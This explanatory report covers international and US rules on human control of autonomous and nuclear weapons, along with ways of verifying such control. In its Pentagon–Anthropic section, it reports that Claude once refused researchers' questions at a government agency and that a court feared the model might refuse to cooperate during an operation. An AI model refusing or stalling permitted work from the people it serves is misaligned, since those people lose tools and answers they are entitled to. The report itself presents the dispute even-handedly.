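The survey supports the claim that people in these nine countries want human control over lethal force, but gives much less support to the claim that public conscience forbids every autonomous weapon. Because the questions did not define human control, the answers cannot show whether respondents would think a commander has enough control when he chooses only the area, the hour and the type of truck.

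## Rules on human control and whether they can be checked

Since 2014, governments have been trying to agree how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of governmental experts adopted "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, a text that 128 countries accepted, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The elements are not binding. They set out what a future agreement might contain, and the experts left open whether that agreement would be a treaty.

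### What the experts agreed

*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), divides the elements into a definition, prohibitions, a requirement of human control, precautions before deployment, and accountability. Delegates changed the wording before adopting it. Austria complained that a few countries had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text lacked important paragraphs.

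In the draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the day of adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that delegates understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. On this reading, a drone with an autonomous mode counts even if its maker sells it as remotely piloted, and so do Patriot and the Phalanx gun. American definitions depend more on use. A missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends the missile to search an area for any tank.

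The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category such as "tanks", from which the system picks its own targets, does not qualify. The exception is close to the Pentagon's rule and has the same weakness, since a formation can scatter before the weapon arrives.

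The definition leaves out some ways people lose awareness of an attack. It does not obviously cover a drone that follows a target its pilot marked before the link failed. It also excludes software like Lavender that only proposes targets. In the December draft, states were asked to reduce automation bias only in connection with autonomous weapons, although the bias is at least as much of a problem for officers who approve a machine's proposals.

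The same draft prohibited four things:

- using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war
- using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires in the circumstances
- using them to attack civilians or civilian objects
- making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

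Most of this repeats existing law. The second prohibition adds the most, because it depends on where and how a commander uses the weapon. A drone that is lawful over an empty desert could be unlawful over a town. A commander who does not understand the weapon cannot anticipate its effects anywhere. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep all the prohibitions and singled out the second. But the state that uses the weapon decides whether its effects were foreseeable.

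### What "human judgement and control" requires

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take. Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), described similar measures in the version then under debate. The table matches the measures in the December draft with the problems they could reduce.

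| Measure in the December draft | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Advance delegation | How large an area or how long a mission is acceptable |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | A machine exceeding its instructions | What counts as significant |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Lost communications link | Whether the weapon can still attack before the mechanism works |
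| A human assessment of legal duties within a chain of command | Approval without understanding | How much that person must know |
| Understandable displays, instructions and training | Mistaken mode setting | How well operators must perform in tests |

These measures would permit the drone in the earlier example, which hunts for army trucks for an hour over ten square kilometres, provided its commander could anticipate the effects. The draft gives no figures for judging whether an hour is too long, though states could set separate limits for different settings.

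In September the phrase became "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to put "human" before both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia had already opposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in a 2024 submission, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

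Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, recorded a narrower interpretation just before adoption. It said the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also understood "must" as a reminder of duties each state already has. On this reading, a state could accept the elements without changing how it uses its weapons.

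Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. But it welcomes the definition, the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and the recognition that compliance requires human control and judgment. Other governments could cite that recognition if a state claims its software can assess the law by itself.

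### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News.

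The new mandate at least commits governments to work on an instrument, which is more than the previous review conference achieved. At that conference, in 2021, governments agreed only to consider proposals during ten days of meetings the following year, Human Rights Watch reported at the time. But a state that opposes a treaty can still block one in 2028.

Support for new rules has grown. In 2021, 40 states wanted new international law. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, so opponents cannot block a resolution there as they can under the CCW.

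At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that existing law applies fully and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He also argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also says that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. American officials have described Aegis and Phalanx as weapons used for decades without controversy, but this overlooks the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

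Austria wants a treaty partly because separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Its delegate told the September meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the expert group's unresolved disputes. China and the United Kingdom took a middle position, welcoming the text and calling for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but not asking for a treaty.

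In March, the ICRC argued for binding rules on the practical grounds that armed forces are loosening their limits on where autonomous weapons operate and what they attack, and that swarms and AI targeting make control harder. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. In August, it proposed that the remaining weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. A house or bridge can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but a machine would have to judge that use. The proposal would exclude such targets and so avoid many of the hardest judgements.

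The UN human rights office also expects weapons that target people to become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty between governments would not bind criminals, but it could reduce production and sales.

Russia and the United States are right that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. It does not set out how long a weapon may search for targets or how much its user must know about the area, and specific rules could help on both points. But the countries with the most use for these weapons might not join a treaty containing such rules. Supporters could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though the United States and Russia never joined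 either of those.

### What the American directive permits

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not ban them. The department last reissued it on 25 January 2023, and Sari (2026), a legal paper on definitions, still cites that version. The directive covers design, testing and use, and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically, according to an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

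A military service that wants to build an autonomous weapon must normally get approval from three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The officials consider, among other things, whether the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment and whether tests show that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts.

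Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, a category in which the Congressional Research Service includes "fire and forget" missiles
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
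- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

Under the condition in the first exemption, a drone with an autonomous mode needs a review even if its operators normally leave that mode off, so a service cannot avoid the review by promising to use only the manual setting. But the directive is internal policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. The Pentagon also does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials have approved a weapon, refused one or waived the process.

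### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, disagreed over whether a supplier could set a stricter limit than the directive. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's February statement. Anthropic had asked for two exceptions to military use of Claude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that current models were not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. This objection concerns current models and does not permanently rule out such weapons.

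The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Since neither US law nor the directive bans autonomous weapons, that phrase would have allowed them. The talks failed. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

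The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It held that the law did not require hostile intent on the company's part, but the dissenting judge believed that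 it did.

Anthropic has challenged that ruling, and 17 former national security officials asked the court in October to reconsider it. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exceptions in its February statement. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although CNBC had reported that it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

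Both sides have a reasonable argument. A commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a battle, and a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. But a contract is a weak way to guarantee human control, because the military can turn to other suppliers. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems. A supplier may also be unable to see how the military uses its model on a secret network. It would then have to trust the customer or build refusals into the model, but the appeals court accepted refusals as evidence of a security risk.

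### What nuclear pledges cover

No comparable dispute has arisen over nuclear launch. Every government that has taken a public position says people will stay in control, but the pledges differ in how much of the process they cover. The table uses the Arms Control Association's collection of official statements, which contains none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Recent commitment | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
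|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" (2022, with the United States) | Yes |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | No |
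| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) | Not stated |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Not stated |

China's wording comes from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024. A year later, China added in a white paper that all relevant weapon systems should be under human control, but did not explain what that means for warning or advice.

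Whether a rule on human control would exclude a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching after the leaders' deaths, depends on the rule's wording. A leader who switched on such a system could claim to have made the decision himself, and so to have met the terms of the US-China statement. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 is stricter. It states that, as a matter of American policy, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A fully automatic American Perimeter would conflict with that policy, because no person would act after the president had switched it on.

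But Section 1638, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, covers only how a decision is carried out, while the administration's pledge also covers the information used to make it. The section is a statement of policy, and the quoted text provides for no inspections or penalties. It is harder to undo than a presidential pledge because a new president cannot repeal it alone.

Even the broader American wording is hard to apply to warning systems, because "human in the loop" has no agreed meaning for software that sorts satellite data. The phrase arguably covers both an analyst who glances at the software's "missile" label and passes it on, and one who checks the raw signal and telephones a radar station. Only the second analyst makes the kind of check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

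Advice and planning raise a similar problem, since a president who chooses from a list prepared by software still makes a human decision, even if the software left an option out. Su and colleagues note that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. States also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, whereas the American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and force management. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment but exclude different systems from it.

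A more useful pledge would name the specific functions it covers. Governments could promise, for example, that a person will examine the original sensor data before any warning reaches a leader, or that no software will remove an option from a plan without notifying the planners. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by identifying features of AI that they all find destabilising. States could hold these talks without revealing how their systems are designed.

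### Why a setting is hard to inspect

Human control can depend on a software setting, which inspectors cannot count the way American and Russian teams counted missiles and warheads for years under the New START treaty. The same weapon can have a person in the loop in one unit and none in another, as with the drones in recent wars. An army could show inspectors one version of its software and load a different one the next day. It could also obey a treaty in peacetime and switch to the autonomous mode when an enemy started jamming its radio links.

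Anyone who knows how a weapon recognises targets can learn to deceive it, so states have a reason to keep this information secret, which makes inspection harder. Türkiye told the expert group that the text should not require states to share source code or training data. The December draft did not call for such sharing. It encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily. It also directed them to investigate possible violations through their own internal procedures, with no provision for outside inspectors.

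Legal reviews are the most established safeguard. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The December draft would extend this requirement to changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon selects targets. A good review can stop a government from fielding a weapon it does not understand, but it cannot reassure a rival, because the government reviews its own weapon and usually keeps the result secret. Frequent software updates also strain the process, because lawyers must either review every update or decide which changes are too small to matter.

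### Sealed records

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control without publishing military secrets. A control station would record each attack, including what the operator saw, which target he chose and when he gave the order. A program would calculate a hash of the record, a short code that does not reveal the contents and would come out different if anyone altered them. The army would give the hash to an outside body at once and keep the record itself. If someone later complained about an attack, inspectors could ask for the record, calculate its hash again and see whether it matched the original.

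Inspectors would need to open only a sample of the records. Suppose an army has sealed 200 records and ten of them are false. Inspectors who open ten at random have a 41 percent chance of picking at least one false record, and if they open 50, the chance is 95 percent. An army that falsified records would therefore run a considerable risk of being caught, provided it could not predict which records the inspectors would choose and the inspectors could recognise a false one.

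That condition is hard to meet. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the army sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. A dishonest army could invent an operator's decision or leave out an attack. To find an unrecorded attack, inspectors would need other evidence, such as wreckage, intercepted signals or witnesses. The station also could not record anything after a drone lost contact.

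A record would also have to show which evidence officers opened and how often they rejected a proposal, because a log showing only that an officer approved each attack in 20 seconds would satisfy a rule that a person must authorise each attack. Armed forces have a reason to keep such records even without a treaty, because they need to find out why their weapons hit the wrong target.

### Limits that outsiders can see

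Some rules could apply to hardware, which is harder to change than a software setting. A weapon that carries only a receiver for radar signals cannot search for people, whatever its software. One with a camera and a powerful computer might attack almost anything. A treaty could therefore allow autonomous weapons with narrow sensors and restrict those with general ones, and investigators could often check compliance by examining wreckage. Armies would probably not accept such a rule, because it would also restrict the cameras and computers that help a pilot hit a target he has chosen himself.

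Rules could also require a radio link, since wreckage like that of the Molniya drone can show that a weapon had no control antenna. But an ordinary cruise missile may not have a link either, so the rule would need an exception for weapons sent to a fixed place that a person had chosen. An antenna also does not prove that anyone was using it. Limits on flight time would be easier to check, since engineers can estimate a drone's endurance from its battery or fuel tank. Such limits would leave less time for the situation to change after launch, but a short flight can still end in an attack on the wrong person.

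Rules can be worth having even if compliance can't be fully verified. States have largely complied with the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, although it has no inspectors. But few armies thought they needed those lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine both have strong reasons to want drones that keep attacking after losing contact with their operators. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be more likely to last if it let armies keep automatic defences against missiles.

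The most dependable checks on nuclear weapons are physical. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, no program can launch a nuclear attack until people have brought the two together, and other countries may be able to see them doing it. But an enemy attack might destroy the warheads or the missiles before anyone could reunite them, and a government that already doubts its weapons would survive is unlikely to accept that risk.
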